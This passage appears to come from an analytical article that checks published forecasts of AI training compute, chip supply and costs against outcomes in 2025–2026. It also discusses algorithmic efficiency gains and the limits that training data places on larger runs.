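Dean thought advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory would limit chip production, but did not expect wafers to be scarce until after 2027, because AI accelerators used at most 3% of TSMC's capacity in the relevant processes in 2023.

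In the forecast, the size of each training run depends on the share of its compute that the developer uses for training. This share is about 40% until early 2027, then falls to 20% by the end of that year as research experiments use more of the compute. Each run's total compute covers both pre-training and later training, so one "run" may include several separate jobs. The runs last between about five months and a year.

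| Forecast | Around 2026 | 2028 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nesov | 4 × 10^27 | 5 × 10^28 | about 10^29 |
| Epoch AI | not given | not given | about 5 × 10^29 |
| Dean | 4 × 10^27 by February 2026, 2 × 10^28 by March 2027 | not given | not given |

Nesov's figure for 2030 assumes that training compute grows 1.4-fold a year after 2028. It is a fifth of Epoch AI's figure, and the gap is no larger because most of the slowdown he expects comes after 2030. If Epoch AI's trend continued, the gap would widen quickly in the early 2030s.

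### How the forecasts compare with 2025 and 2026

Dean's forecast can be checked most closely, since it gives figures for each year.

| | Dean's forecast | Outcome or latest estimate |
|---|---|---|
| World AI compute, end of 2025 | 18 million H100-equivalents | About 20 million sold, of which 12–16 million were running |
| Leading developer's compute costs, 2025 | $12.5–16 billion | About $16 billion at OpenAI |
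| Leading developer's compute costs, 2026 | $30–40 billion | $50 billion planned at OpenAI |
| BF16 peak of a Rubin GPU | 6 × 10^15 FLOP/s | 4 × 10^15 FLOP/s |
| Largest run by February 2026 | 4 × 10^27 FLOP | 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the largest known |

The forecasts of supply and spending were close or slightly too low. If chip sales in 2026 follow Epoch AI's 2.5-fold growth rate, the total sold by the end of the year will exceed 50 million H100-equivalents, compared with Dean's forecast of 40 million. Rubin's BF16 speed fell short of his forecast, but its FP8 speed of 17.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s is well above twice his BF16 figure.

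The largest known training run is one-eighth the size Dean predicted. AI Futures Project similarly found in its own review that compute growth was mostly on pace, except possibly for the largest run. The exception matters because a forecast can be right about chips and money but wrong about how developers use them.

Nesov's hardware forecast was accurate. He expected Abilene to have 400,000 to 500,000 Blackwell GPUs in 2026, and Epoch AI's November estimate of about 1.02 million H100-equivalents corresponds to roughly 400,000. He also calculated that such a site could do a 4 × 10^27 FLOP training run, but there is no evidence yet of that run.

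His prices for 2028 look optimistic for BF16 training. A $140 billion system that does 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP/s would cost about $9,300 per 10^15 FLOP/s. At the estimated rack prices of $7.8–9.1 million, Rubin costs $27,000 to $32,000 per 10^15 FLOP/s in BF16, excluding storage, buildings and networking outside the rack. In FP8, it costs $6,200 to $7,200. His cost trend therefore still holds if developers train in FP8, but it would not hold in BF16 unless prices fell by two-thirds in two years.

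Epoch AI's forecast to 2030 is harder to judge so soon. Revenue has grown much faster than the threefold rate Epoch AI assumed, and the largest site's compute has grown 3.3-fold a year, but these are both inputs to the forecast. Its main prediction is about the size of the largest models, and Grok 4 is still the largest on Epoch AI's list.

### Why the largest run may lag behind the largest site

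If it trained in FP8 at the 33% utilisation that NVIDIA measured on GB300s, Colossus 2 could complete a run of about 8 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days, or 17 times Grok 4's compute. In December 2025, *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) made a similar comparison using 16-bit performance. At 16-bit performance, the largest site at the time could have matched Grok 4's total in less than six weeks.

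Developers evidently want their chips for other work. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites an estimate by Epoch AI's You that a run of 10^27 FLOP would take at least 200,000 GPUs. OpenAI had around 500,000 at the time, and You told Transformer that tying up about half of them for three months "would be pretty irresponsible". OpenAI also needed its GPUs to run experiments and to serve users, which took 44% of its compute according to one estimate.

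Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute rose from 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 to 386,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. If AI Futures Project is right that nobody trained a model much larger than GPT-4.5 during 2025, OpenAI quadrupled its compute that year without making its largest run substantially bigger.

A larger model also costs more to run, because each active parameter adds arithmetic for every token. Developers therefore have a reason to train a smaller model for longer, or to use the compute for reinforcement learning.

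Reinforcement learning also complicates the FLOP count. Dean assumes that post-training reaches only 20% utilisation, compared with 35% in pre-training. If a developer moved half of its chip time from pre-training to reinforcement learning, total FLOP would fall by about a fifth, even with the same chips running for the same number of hours.

Analysts also have to decide which work counts as training. Epoch AI left the Go-playing systems AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero out of its historical trend because most of their compute went to simulating games for training data, and including them would have distorted the trend. Language models now also generate much of their own training data, such as synthetic text and attempts at tasks, so two analysts could report quite different compute totals for the same model depending on whether they count that work.

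These reasons make it likely that the largest run has grown less than fivefold a year since Grok 4, but they don't show that developers have reached a limit. A company with access to a million H100-equivalents could do a training run ten times the size of Grok 4's without waiting for another site, if it thought the result was worth the lost experiments and customers. The largest run could therefore stay the same size for two years and then jump.

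The share of compute used for training could also keep falling. If a developer's total compute grew 3.4-fold in a year, as Dean forecast, while that share fell from 40% to 20%, its training compute would grow only 1.7-fold.

### More capability from the same compute

Better algorithms let a developer reach a given level of capability with less compute. Epoch AI estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves threefold a year, with an interval of twofold to sixfold. Multiplying this rate by the growth in training compute gives the growth in effective compute, which is the compute a developer would have needed for the same result with the old algorithms.

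| | Training compute | Effective compute |
|---|---|---|
| Recent trend | × 5 a year | × 15 a year |
| Spending stops growing | × 1.4 a year | × 4.2 a year |

If spending stopped growing, growth in training compute would fall by nearly 80%, from 2.3 doublings a year to 0.5. Growth in effective compute would fall by a little under half, from 3.9 doublings a year to 2.1. AI progress would therefore slow much less than the growth of training compute, as long as algorithms kept improving at the same rate.

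Recent benchmark results support this. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. Capability improved faster while the largest known training run grew slowly. Reasoning models also use more compute when they answer, so algorithms account for only part of the gain.

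Algorithmic progress may slow when compute growth slows, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. Another commenter on Nesov's post guesses, with low confidence, that the rate of algorithmic progress would take two or three years to halve if companies stopped adding chips and staff. On this view, if compute growth slowed by 2029, AI progress would not obviously slow until around 2031 or 2032.

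Some algorithmic gains also require more data. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token. Nesov cites measurements showing that a model that uses one in 32 needs about six times as much text per active parameter as a dense model to make the best use of its compute. He estimates that a training run of 4 × 10^27 FLOP with such a model would ideally use 400 trillion tokens. Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, held about 240 trillion tokens before 2023, with no quality filtering.

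Developers can repeat their data up to about five times with little loss, so 80 trillion good tokens would be enough for that run. At 5 × 10^28 FLOP, the ideal rises to 1,400 trillion tokens, which would mean repeating 100 trillion tokens 14 times. Nesov expects this to work poorly and thinks developers would use some of the compute for other purposes, such as training on video. In its report on 2030, Epoch AI says developers could overcome the shortage with synthetic data and with images, audio and video.
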